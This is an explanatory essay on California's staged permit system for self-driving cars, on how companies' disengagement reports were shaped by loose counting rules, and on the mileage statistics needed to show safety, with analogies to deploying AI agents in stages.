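# What California's Reporting and Permit Rules for Self-Driving Cars Teach About Staged Deployment of AI Agents

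## How does California license self-driving cars, and what did it make companies report?

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle (AV), has an automated system that does all the driving within set conditions, without a human watching the road. Much of the American development of AVs has taken place on California's streets, and the state has allowed them in stages. Its legislature passed the founding law in 2012. In 2014 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which also registers cars and licenses human drivers, issued rules for testing AVs with a trained person at the wheel. Rules for testing without a person at the wheel, and for offering AVs to the public, followed in April 2018. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) ranks the changes the DMV made on April 28, 2026 as the most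 significant since the 2018 rules.

Companies need a permit for each stage, and those that test have had to report to the DMV on their testing. For over a decade, the best-known of these filings was the disengagement report, a yearly account of each time a test car went back to human driving because of a failure or for safety. The DMV abolished it in the 2026 revision.

The rules cover Levels 3 to 5 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale of driving automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself, but a person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need that person when operating within set conditions, and a Level 5 car has no such limits. Ordinary driver assistance, where software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, is below Level 3, so the permit rules don't cover it.

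### The three permits

A company starts with a drivered testing permit. The current rules for this stage, the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the company to first test the car under controlled conditions that imitate the roads it is meant for, and to show that it could pay $5 million in damages. A safety driver who works for the company sits at the wheel, watches the car and takes over when needed. The company must train these drivers and certify their records, and it can't use anyone convicted of drunk driving in the previous ten years. The permit lasts two years, and a $3,600 fee covers ten cars and twenty drivers.

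A driverless testing permit lets a company test cars with no one in the driver's seat. The driving system must be Level 4 or 5. The car must keep a communication link to remote staff, who can advise it when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Some companies may also use remote drivers, who steer and brake from a distance. The company must tell local authorities where and when it will test, and give police and fire departments a plan for dealing with a car that has no driver. Members of the public may ride in a test car, with or without a safety driver, but the company cannot charge them.

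A car with a deployment permit is no longer in the testing program, and the company can offer it to the public through a ride service, sale or lease. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the permit stays valid until the DMV withdraws it or the company gives it up. A Level 3 car can go straight from testing with a driver to deployment, since it will still have someone in the driver's seat.

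Driverless testing and deployment permits apply within an operational design domain (ODD), which is the area, road types, speeds, weather and times of day in which a system is approved to drive. The company proposes the ODD and the DMV approves it. A robotaxi might be allowed on one city's surface streets at any hour, but not on freeways or in heavy fog. A company that applies for deployment must also certify that it has designed its cars so that they cannot drive themselves outside the ODD.

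### What a company must show to move up

Before 2026, California set no minimum distance that a company had to drive at one stage before applying for the next. The 2018 rules relied on the company's own assessment of safety. PropertyCasualty360's *California DMV approves driverless testing and public use rules for autonomous vehicles* (2018) reports that an applicant for deployment certified that it had tested the vehicle and was satisfied that it was safe. The 2026 rules keep that certification and add a minimum distance at each stage.

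| Vehicle | Miles before driverless testing | Further miles before driverless deployment | Miles before a change such as a new area or road type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed (up to 25 mph) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Light (up to 10,000 pounds) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Heavy (10,001 pounds or more) | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The mileage minimums are totals for a company's test fleet, so ten cars can meet the light-vehicle minimum by driving 5,000 miles each. The miles must be driven in autonomous mode on public roads, throughout the intended ODD. For heavy trucks, which California barred until April 2026, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required at each step may be driven in other states if the company supplies the same reports for that driving. Lawyers at Covington, writing on the blog Inside Global Tech, calculate that the two steps together require at least 100,000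 miles before driverless deployment for light vehicles and a million for heavy ones.

The rules set no maximum failure rate over those miles. A company must submit data with its application, which for driverless testing means the past year's system failures and their causes, its crash reports and its episodes of hard braking, but the DMV sets no limit on any of these numbers. A company with five system failures in 50,000 miles and another with five hundred over the same distance would both meet the mileage requirement.

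The two upper permits differ slightly in how the California DMV judges risk. At the testing stage, the DMV may refuse an applicant if it finds that the cars pose "an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". At the deployment stage, more of the burden falls on the company, which must have done enough testing to satisfy the DMV that no such risk exists. Neither set of rules puts a number on "unreasonable risk" or includes it among its defined terms.

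There is a case for not setting a fixed limit on system failures, because companies count their own failures and a limit would give them a reason to count fewer. But without one, an outsider cannot tell from the rules how good a car has to be. The 50,000-mile threshold measures only the amount of test driving, so a company could meet it with a mediocre system.

The other new requirement, the safety case, is meant to deal with quality. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the words of the California DMV, it should be a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the company's engineering has dealt with unreasonable risk. The evidence has to cover five subjects:

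- functional safety, which concerns harm from faults in hardware or software
- safety of the intended function, which concerns harm when nothing is broken but the design falls short, as when a working camera system misreads an unusual scene
- the safety of the AI components
- cybersecurity
- day-to-day operations, such as maintenance and remote staff

Starting with the first drivered permit, companies must give the DMV a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, but not the full safety case. The DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. How demanding the requirement is will depend on those reviewers, because the rules list topics to address but mostly leave the standard of proof to "relevant standards and best practices".

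Seven kinds of change require a permit holder to apply again: a different automation level, a new type of road, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, a new area, different days or hours, the removal of a restriction, and a new vehicle model. A new version of the driving software is not on the list, and a company applying for deployment must certify that it will update the software as necessary to improve safety. The system on the road can therefore change a good deal under the same permit, as long as updates do not add functions the company never disclosed or bring about one of the seven changes.

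### A second agency for passengers

A DMV deployment permit lets a company operate its self-driving vehicles on public roads, but running a robotaxi business requires separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers in them. The CPUC regulates charter and limousine operators and handles AV passenger service under the same kind of license.

Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, lay out the CPUC's side as two categories with two permits each. Under a pilot permit a company can give rides but cannot charge for them; under a deployment permit it can collect fares. Each comes in a version with a safety driver and a version without. (The word "deployment" thus names a permit at both agencies, and a company needs the DMV's before it can get the CPUC's.)

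To let a company charge fares for driverless rides, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) mainly requires a Passenger Safety Plan. According to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the plan must explain, among other things, how riders will find the right car, how they can reach a human during the trip, how the company will handle a hostile person inside or outside the vehicle, and how all of this works for a passenger who cannot see or walk. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, applied for permission to charge fares in December 2022 and received it in August 2023.

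The same document shows how the two agencies divide authority. In early 2026 San Diego's transit authority protested against Waymo's plan to extend its paid service, partly because stalled cars could block streets and trolley tracks. CPUC staff answered that the DMV was responsible for whether the vehicles could operate safely on public roads, and that local control was a question for a general rulemaking. They approved the plan that August. The DMV had already approved the cars for the wider area in November 2025, and its rules entitle local authorities to written notice but not a veto. A city worried about blocked tracks can therefore object at the CPUC and be told that the matter belongs to the DMV. The 2026 revision kept this arrangement and left the CPUC's requirements unchanged, as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes.

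### The disengagement report

The DMV made companies report how often a car's system had to give up control during testing. The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as "a deactivation of the autonomous mode" in particular circumstances. One was a detected failure of the technology, such as a sensor dropping out and the system handing control to the safety driver. Another was when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the safety driver to take manual control immediately, for instance because the car was drifting toward a cyclist. For cars with nobody at the wheel, the definition covered shutting off the system because the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it.

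Companies did not have to report routine switches to manual driving, such as those at the end of a shift. Cases were less clear when a driver took over early out of caution and the car might have handled the situation safely. The company filing the report judged whether safety had "required" the takeover. Chen and Shladover conclude that the requirement was too imprecise to produce uniform or complete reporting of the disengagements that mattered for safety.

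Every company with a testing permit, with or without a human driver in the car, had to file a yearly report covering December 1 to November 30. The report gave the miles driven in autonomous mode and described where and under what conditions each disengagement happened. It excluded testing on private roads, in other states and in simulation, so a company that tested mostly in Arizona could report few miles in California. The California DMV warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), its press release for the year to November 2025, that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies.

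Companies did not have to report disengagements for deployed cars, so a company with both test cars and deployed cars reported them only for the test cars. Chen and Shladover observe that companies also stopped sending the DMV their mileage after deployment. This is arguably the bigger loss, because crash counts are of little use without the distance driven. Two other sources provided some of the missing data. The CPUC collected quarterly figures on miles, trips and crashes from companies that carried passengers, and federal rules required crash reports regardless of which state permit a company held. The measures that replaced the disengagement report in 2026, including counts of system failures and of cars stranded in traffic, mostly apply to deployed vehicles as well.

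### How many companies, how many miles

In June 2026 the California Assembly Transportation Committee counted 36 companies with a permit to test with a safety driver, down from a peak of 58. Six had received a permit for driverless testing. The committee's deployment figures are not entirely consistent. It lists three companies that have received a driverless deployment permit and one with a permit for a Level 3 car, but it puts the number of current holders at "one or two" and elsewhere names Waymo as the only one. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi business, lost its driverless testing and deployment permits after a crash in 2023.

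The number of permits falls sharply from the lower permit stages to the higher ones. The mileage minimums cannot be the reason, since they had been in force for only about six weeks when the committee counted the permits. The difficulty and cost of the technology probably explain more of the drop than the rules do, though we can't confirm that from permit counts alone.

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year ending November 30, 2025, and 4.192 million of those miles were driverless. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, counting both test and other driving, and carried passengers for 32.3 million of them. The disengagement reports exclude any miles Waymo drove under its deployment permit.

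### Why software agents come into it

A software agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code terminal or a payment account. An agent asked to arrange a business trip can search for flights, fill in the forms and pay. It can also book the wrong week, or share a document it should have kept private, before anyone notices.

Tests in a laboratory or on a closed track do not cover everything a self-driving car or an AI agent will meet in use, so developers have to do some of their learning among people who never agreed to take part. Releasing the system in stages limits how much can go wrong in the meantime. The parts of California's scheme have rough counterparts for agents. A user who approves each of the agent's steps does something like the safety driver's job. The counterpart of an ODD is the agent's permitted scope, which is the set of tools,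 data, spending limits, users and tasks it may work with. An intervention, in which a human stops, corrects or takes over from the agent during a task, is much like a disengagement.

It is less clear how closely AI agents resemble self-driving cars. An agent has no mileage and isn't confined to particular streets, its developer can run thousands of copies at once, and the version in use this month may not be the one tested last month.

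## What did the disengagement numbers show, and how were they distorted?

Most readers reduced the disengagement reports to a single rate, either disengagements per 1,000 miles or miles per disengagement. By that measure, self-driving cars were improving fast. Harris's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo had 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles of California testing in 2016, or about 0.2 per 1,000 miles, down from 0.8 the year before. For 2018, Waymo reported a rate of 0.09. In 2019, Waymo averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and its main rival, Cruise, averaged 12,221, according to Claims Journal.

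| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise, miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | about 56 |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | about 5,200 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 |
| 2020 | about 30,000 | 28,520 |

Cruise's 2016 entry is based on the rate of about 18 disengagements per 1,000 miles given in an earlier Claims Journal article (2018), and its 2018 entry is calculated from the 134% improvement it reported for 2019. *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* (Bigelow, 2018) gives the 2017 figures. Cruise's 2020 figure is the company's own, as quoted in The Robot Report, and Waymo's is an estimate from *California Disengagement Reports reveal tidbits* (Templeton, 2021), a column by a writer who once worked for Waymo.

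Journalists used these rates to rank companies, although the DMV warned against such comparisons. When Apple's first filing came out in February 2019, MacRumors published *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019), and 9to5Mac published *Apple ranks worst in self-driving car disengagements, California DMV data shows*. VentureBeat called the reports one of the few ways to compare the industry's leaders, since there were no federal rules.

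The companies were also inconsistent about this. Waymo said in a post on its 2018 figures that the lower rate showed its cars were getting better at handling a wide variety of situations. A year later, it tweeted that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief technology officer, wrote in January 2020 that it was "a myth" that disengagements reveal much about readiness for commercial use. In early 2021, Cruise announced on its blog that it had driven 28,520 miles per disengagement, with none in the final quarter.

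A disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the number of miles driven. Companies had some control over both counts and over whether they had to file at all. Adjusting any of these could amount to gaming, which means improving a reported number without improving what it is meant to measure. Gaming doesn't require bad intent, and much of what companies are known to have done looks like ordinary discretion under a vague rule.

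### Which takeovers counted

Harris reports that Waymo's safety drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year and that Waymo left most of those takeovers out of its filings. For each takeover, the company simulated what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened, and reported the takeover only if the car would have done something unsafe. Waymo calculated that nine of the 2016 disengagements would otherwise have ended with the car hitting something or someone, compared with 13 the year before.

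Waymo drove about 50% more miles in 2016 than in 2015, so by those collision figures its rate of simulated collisions fell by a little more than half. Its disengagement rate, the headline number, fell by three quarters over the same period, which made the improvement look larger.

Templeton thinks Waymo's approach is probably the right one and would like every company to adopt it, though he notes that only Waymo had explained its method. But the disengagement number then depends on a simulator's estimates of how a cyclist or another driver would have reacted, and outsiders had to trust those estimates.

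Bosch, the German parts supplier, reported 1,467 disengagements per 1,000 miles in 2016, roughly 7,000 times Waymo's rate. It had driven only 983 miles, in three cars. ITS International reported that, a year earlier, Bosch had described all 625 of its disengagements as planned tests of the technology. Bosch later told Bigelow that it used its California cars to try out unusual situations for products that weren't close to launch. Its figures are therefore very weak evidence of how a finished Bosch system would drive.

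Apple is the clearest case of a company changing what it counted, because it described the change in a letter to the DMV, summarized by AppleInsider. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple recorded every time a driver took over or the software handed back control. It counted 76,557 of these events in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. From July 2018, it reported only "Important Disengagements", those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. Apple had 28 of these in the next 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles.

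The reported rate thus fell by a factor of about 6,000 when the definition changed. Apple's cars may also have improved that summer, but the two counts can't show by how much. Apple ranked last based on a figure of about one disengagement every 1.1 miles, which covered a reporting year that included months under both definitions. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) took back much of the site's verdict from the day before. For 2019, Apple reported one disengagement every 118 miles, which was about a hundred times better than the previous year's 1.1-mile figure but 17 times worse than the 2,005-mile figure.

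Apple told the DMV what it had changed, but Cruise disclosed less. Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country* reports that Cruise listed only disengagements from what it called "planned tests", and that in an earlier filing it listed only "qualifying" ones and declined to explain the term. The article describes a Cruise car that a passerby thought had run a red light in San Francisco in November 2017. Cruise said the light changed while the car was on the crosswalk, and the safety driver took over and drove on to avoid blocking it. Cruise left the takeover out of its filing because, it said, there had been no system failure and no immediate safety need.

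Jalopnik thought the takeover surely qualified, though people could disagree about whether safety required the driver to take over from a car stopped on a crosswalk. The episode shows that Cruise could decide that question itself, and that the public learned about the takeover only because someone happened to be watching.

The same article makes a more serious charge, based on one unnamed person who had been involved in Cruise's testing. Cruise reported six disengagements in nearly 2,300 miles of San Francisco driving in November 2016. The source said a single car normally had four or five safety-related disengagements every couple of hours, over a few dozen miles. If that was typical of the whole fleet, the true number for the month would have been in the hundreds. No document supports the claim, and the source may have defined "safety-related" more broadly than Cruise's lawyers did.

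Companies also differed in which disengagements they counted. Nissan left out those at the start and finish of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them. Safety drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy, for instance when a test car hesitated too long at an intersection and others were waiting to pass. The rule didn't require companies to report these takeovers, because they involved no danger, but companies could report them anyway. Apple called its own early counts "over-inclusive".

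Such choices can change the rate a lot. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles on the same streets, with identical cars and equally careful drivers, and each has 200 takeovers with the same causes.

| What happened | Takeovers in each fleet | Company A reports | Company B reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car would have done something unsafe | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The system failed and handed over control | 5 | 5 | 5 |
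| The driver was worried, but the car would have coped | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| The driver took over as a courtesy to other traffic | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 200 | 20 |
| Miles per disengagement | | 500 | 5,000 |

Company B looks ten times safer than Company A, although their fleets are equally safe. Both companies can defend their filings. When in doubt, A assumes that its driver needed to take over, and it includes courtesy takeovers for completeness. B replays each takeover, as Waymo did, and drops the ones that turn out not to have mattered. If B's cars were three times as dangerous, with 60 events in the top two rows instead of 20, B would still report less than a third of A's total, and a newspaper would still rank it first.

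Waymo reported 13,219 miles per disengagement in 2019, 8% more than Cruise's 12,221. The definition of a disengagement is so loose that no one can tell from this difference whose car drove better.

### Why a hesitant safety driver improves the score

Test drivers are supposed to take over at the first doubt, but each takeover may worsen the company's disengagement numbers. According to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*, Vogt, the CTO, wrote that many takeovers at Cruise were courtesies or cautious reactions to situations the car could have handled. He compared them to sitting in the back of someone else's car and wanting to grab the wheel when something crazy happens on the road. Because people treated a long run without human help as proof that the technology was ready, companies had a reason to plan their driving to avoid situations that might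 prompt a takeover.

Chris Urmson once led Google's self-driving project and then ran the startup Aurora. He told Bloomberg, in an interview that Claims Journal carried, that if a company or the public judges progress by the disengagement rate, "you create this kind of odd incentive", and drivers start to second-guess themselves in the moment. Templeton also warns against making safety drivers afraid to act "because of some government report".

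Waymo's 2016 numbers suggest why this incentive is dangerous. If "many thousands" of takeovers means at least 3,000, and nine of them prevented a collision, then fewer than one in 300 did. A driver who waits another second will nearly always find that the car avoids a collision without help. In the rare remaining case, the car hits someone. Each harmless delay improves the company's disengagement rate by leaving one less takeover to count, while the crash may hardly affect the rate because it goes into a separate report.

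A rule that counts every takeover leaves the company the least discretion, but it also puts the most pressure on drivers not to take over, because each precautionary takeover raises the total. Waymo's method lets drivers take over whenever they are nervous, since takeovers that look needless in simulation aren't counted. But outsiders then have to trust the company's judgment about which takeovers were needless.

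It is hard to say how often drivers avoided disengaging to protect the number. Urmson and Templeton describe a pressure to do so, but neither gives an example of a driver who did. The evidence is stronger that the count depended heavily on the drivers' state of mind. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) reviews earlier research on the filings, including a study of the data up to 2020 in which test drivers had started 80% of the disengagements, either because a maneuver made them uncomfortable or because they didn't trust the car enough to wait. The disengagement rate can therefore fall because drivers get used to the car, even if the software hasn't changed.

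### Which miles counted

A disengagement rate uses miles to measure exposure, the amount of activity in which something could have gone wrong. Miles measure exposure poorly when some are much harder to drive than others. *Defining Progress in 2020* (Urmson, 2020) compares 100 million miles in a flat, dry, empty place with 100 miles in a busy city like Pittsburgh. Vogt, quoted in VentureBeat (2020), makes the same point by comparing beginners' ski slopes with the hardest runs on the mountain.

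A company could also avoid disengagements by not attempting certain maneuvers. Aurora's drivers used to take over before every unprotected left turn, where a car has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow, because the system hadn't learned to make one. Urmson calls these "policy disengagements", and Aurora stopped needing them for left turns once the software could handle the maneuver. A rival that planned its routes to avoid unprotected left turns would have had no such disengagements, but it would also have learned nothing about making those turns.

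Vogt accused companies of doing this sort of thing in public demonstrations by curating their routes, avoiding areas with cyclists and pedestrians, and limiting the maneuvers a car would try. He named no one, and his own company did nearly all of its California testing in San Francisco, so he had an interest in persuading people that easier driving made its competitors look better. Fenwick (2020), a law firm's critique of the reports, passes on a similar accusation that some unnamed companies made their test driving easier over time so that they would appear to be improving.

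Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, used a hypothetical to describe the incentive in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*. If he registered in California and never tested there, he would look good. To look even better, he would drive "a ton of easy freeway miles" in the state and do his real testing elsewhere.

Freeway miles may not have been easier than street miles, though. One study that Ward reviews, covering filings up to November 2018, found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. This may partly reflect which companies drove where. Waymo and Cruise drove more than 95% of the state's test miles in 2017 and had the lowest disengagement rates among companies with substantial mileage, so the type of road they used most would have looked easy.

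Keeping miles out of the California reports is better documented, although companies had many reasons for it besides appearances. Waymo's testing in California fell from 635,868 miles in 2016 to 352,545 in 2017. It drove nearly two million miles nationwide in 2017, much of it around Phoenix, so more than four fifths of its road testing was outside the California reports. Honda and Volkswagen held California testing permits in 2016 but drove no autonomous miles on the state's public roads, preferring private courses or other states. Aurora did most of its testing in simulation. *Aurora's 2019 California DMV Disengagement Report* (Urmson, 2020) describes over 735,000 virtual tests a day and says that the company's disengagement rate on real roads had barely changed, from 11.5 to 10.6 per 1,000 miles, "by design", because it was using its road miles to look for harder situations.

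A company's disengagement rate also depends on which software it tests in California. Fenwick quotes the reporter Jack Stewart's example of a company that tries out each new, buggy build near its California headquarters while running a smooth commercial service in Arizona. Its California rate would look terrible. Later, the reports lost miles as companies moved from testing to deployment. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority notes in its *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* that reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024, and thinks Waymo's shift to deployment was the likely cause.

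Cruise's 2017 filings show that a company's disengagement rate could fit poorly with its crash record. In the first three months of the reporting year, its cars drove 11,839 miles with 30 disengagements, or one every 395 miles. In the last three months, they drove 62,689 miles with 12, or one every 5,224. Bigelow found that over the same year, Cruise's cars drove 26% of the miles but were in 21 of the 27 crashes that companies testing AVs reported in California. In September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements.

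Cruise attributed this partly to the complicated traffic in San Francisco, where it had driven more than 125,000 of its 131,676 miles. That is a reasonable explanation for the crashes. When another driver rear-ends a test car at a red light, there is a crash but perhaps no disengagement, and Fenwick says nearly all the AV collisions companies reported in the first months of 2020 were of this kind. But heavy traffic should also require safety drivers to step in more often. By the end of 2017, Cruise was driving on what it called the most complex streets and reporting about as few disengagements per mile as Waymo, while crashing about 14 times as often per mile over the year.

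Cruise's software may have improved that quickly, but Cruise may also have become stricter about what "qualified", or its drivers may have become more relaxed. The filings don't show how much each of these contributed, and the crash counts are small (Waymo had four). Still, anyone who looked only at the disengagement rate would have seen Cruise catching up with the leader, and wouldn't have known that Cruise's cars were in most of the state's AV crashes.

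### Who had to file

A company with no reportable test miles has no disengagement rate. Tesla held a California testing permit for years but reported very little. It reported no disengagements for 2015. For 2016 it reported 182 in 550 miles, nearly all from four cars over one long weekend in October. Harris suggests that Tesla may have been filming a promotional video at the time. For 2017 it reported zero autonomous miles and said it was learning from data collected by customers' cars. In 2019 it made a single 12-mile trip around its Palo Alto headquarters, without a disengagement.

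Tesla could do this because it argued that its "Full Self-Driving" system was only driver assistance, or Level 2, which the permit rules don't cover. Templeton thought in 2021 that this argument was fair for customers trying out the test version, but weaker for any Tesla engineer who drove the car to develop a fully autonomous one.

Tesla began selling rides in the San Francisco Bay Area under the name "Robotaxi". Pat Tsen, a deputy executive director at the CPUC, said in an interview reported in Electrek's *California regulator confirms Tesla is ‘not operating an autonomous vehicle service’* that Tesla has the same kind of charter permit as a limousine company. The CPUC treats the person in the front seat as the driver, whatever tools that person uses. Companies in the state's AV passenger programs have to file detailed trip data, including "stoppage events", where a car is stuck for more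 than two minutes or needs remote help. As of early 2026, Tesla didn't have to file this data.

Tesla (2026) defended the arrangement in comments to the CPUC that February. California law does not define a vehicle as autonomous if its system can't drive without a human's active control or monitoring. Tesla agreed with the ride-hailing company Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the AV programs, but said it would accept separate rules on driver training and notice to passengers. It opposed Waymo's proposal to bar companies from calling a Level 2 service "driverless" or "robotaxi", arguing that the law already prohibits misleading advertising.

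The text of the law supports Tesla on the definition. But because the definition depends on whether a human has to supervise, a company can offer rides under a name that suggests autonomy without those rides appearing in the AV data. The same filing cites Tesla's own safety report for its claim that a driver using Tesla's system is seven times less likely to be in an accident. Unlike Waymo, Tesla doesn't have to give the CPUC trip records that outsiders can compare with its safety claims.

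Uber had tried a similar argument in 2016, with less success. On December 14 it began giving rides in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without a testing permit. According to Consumer Watchdog, Anthony Levandowski, who ran the program, said none was needed because each car had two technicians in the front seats at all times. The DMV disagreed, and two days later, in the California Attorney General's *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (2016), state lawyers told Uber to take the cars off the road until it had the permit that 20 other companies had obtained. Uber refused the same day, according to Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016).

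On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles. Uber stopped testing in California the same day (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). It kept testing in Arizona and Pennsylvania, which didn't require disengagement reports. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, suspected that Uber had wanted to avoid those reports, since the permit cost only $150. The group was guessing at Uber's motive, and the reason Uber gave was its reading of the law.

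The reporting schedule caused other gaps. A company that began testing in California in 2016 didn't have to publish its disengagements until early 2018. When the 2017 reports came out, 50 companies held testing permits, but only 19 had to file.

### What researchers got out of the filings

Academics had the same trouble as journalists, and their results are also hard to combine with one another. The DMV gave companies no list of causes to choose from, so each group of researchers made up its own categories, as *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes in its review of earlier studies. Fenwick had found the companies' wording similarly loose. "Perception discrepancy", the most common explanation in the 2019 filings, could mean anything from a precaution to an extremely hazardous malfunction. A "planned" disengagement could be a deliberately created fault or just one that the company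 expected from immature software.

Ward combined the 6,584 disengagement reports from the 2023 filings and found only 312 distinct descriptions, about one for every 21 events, because each company tended to reuse its own template. Ward then grouped the descriptions by shared words and applied the groups to all of the events. More than half of the events, 3,566, fell into one broad group, in which the car had departed from expected safe behavior. Ward attributed 1,926 of these to wrong predictions that led to a poor motion plan, meaning roughly that the car misjudged what others would do and chose its path accordingly.

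That could show where self-driving software is weak. But if a company files a thousand reports with the same sentence, that sentence counts a thousand times in the totals, so the most common "cause" may partly reflect one frequent filer's wording. Ward also describes other researchers' attempt to turn filings up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios. They found the data very repetitive, and many entries had too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

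Studies of the early years found that total disengagements rose with total miles, as expected. A later study, using data up to 2019, found that disengagements started by the car became less frequent as companies gained experience, while those started by drivers remained common. This fits with improving software and cautious drivers, but companies may also have changed how they counted disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) put both Waymo and Cruise at around 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for the two years to November 2019. However precisely such a model describes the reported events, it can't recover those that a company decided not to report.

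Disengagements also predicted crashes poorly. Ward cites a study of the filings up to January 2017 that found one crash for every 178 disengagements. In 2017, Cruise had one crash for every five disengagements, and Waymo had one for every 16. At the earlier rate, Cruise would have had fewer than one crash that year, but it had 21.

### The case for keeping them anyway

The reports had defenders, and some of the companies' complaints about them were self-serving. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous transportation, told Bloomberg that some objections were valid but others came across as "disingenuous". Companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but they already had to describe the conditions of each disengagement. Many filed boilerplate descriptions when they could have supplied much of the missing context.

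Individual takeovers are useful to engineers. Aurora turned its drivers' takeovers into virtual tests for new versions of its software, so one bad lane change on the road could become a permanent check. Waymo said that disengagements in new territory were good because each one exposed a problem it could fix. Companies don't need to count disengagements the same way to use them like this. *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, an earlier post on Templeton's blog, lists what a replay can reveal about a takeover: driver nerves, another driver's mistake, a car that froze and blocked traffic, or a collision that would have happened. But companies would presumably have kept logs of takeovers without a state rule, because they needed them to build the product.

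The stronger defense of the rule is that it gave outsiders something to check. Jalopnik could look for Pickle's takeover in a public file and find it missing, and Bigelow could compare Cruise's disengagements with its crashes. A company's trend was also informative when its counting method and test area stayed roughly the same, and Waymo's record over several years is probably the best example. Arizona, Nevada and Michigan all hosted self-driving tests without requiring such figures. John Simpson of Consumer Watchdog said of testing outside California, "We have no idea what's happening."

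## How much driving would show that a self-driving car is safe?

Companies have much less discretion over whether a crash happened than over whether a takeover counted. But crashes are rare, so a dangerous car can drive a long way without one. Statistics can provide at least a rough estimate of how far a car must drive without a crash before its record is meaningful evidence of safety.

### The rule of three

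Suppose a car has the same small chance of crashing in every mile, whatever happened in earlier miles. If its crash rate is r per mile, it will average rn crashes in n miles. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events, the chance that it has no crashes in those n miles is e^(−rn).

If a car crashes at an average rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is e^(−rn). That chance is 5% when r is about 3/n, and smaller at higher rates. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the crash rate, the highest rate that is still plausible after n miles without a crash. The rule works for any kind of event and any measure of exposure, including the number of tasks a software agent attempts.

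Kalra and Paddock used nearly the same formula in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

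| What the driving must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than the human rate, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

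California's minimum of 50,000 test miles for light vehicles is tiny by comparison. Even 50,000 miles without a crash would rule out only crash rates above about one per 16,700 miles. According to figures Waymo cites, 10.5 million American vehicles were in police-reported crashes over 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about one per 300,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have nearly a one in five chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without a crash.

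A light vehicle needs 100,000 miles before driverless deployment. If those miles were crash-free, they would rule out crash rates above one per 33,000 miles, which is about nine times the human rate. Only the million miles required for heavy trucks would bring that limit close to the average for human drivers, and that average covers all vehicles, not just trucks. California doesn't require any of these miles to be crash-free. In the miles before driverless testing, a safety driver can also prevent some of the crashes the software would have caused.

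### What happens when there are crashes

One event raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and a second raises it to 6.3/n. A fleet with one death would therefore need about 435 million miles, instead of 275 million, to show that it was no worse than human drivers were in 2013.

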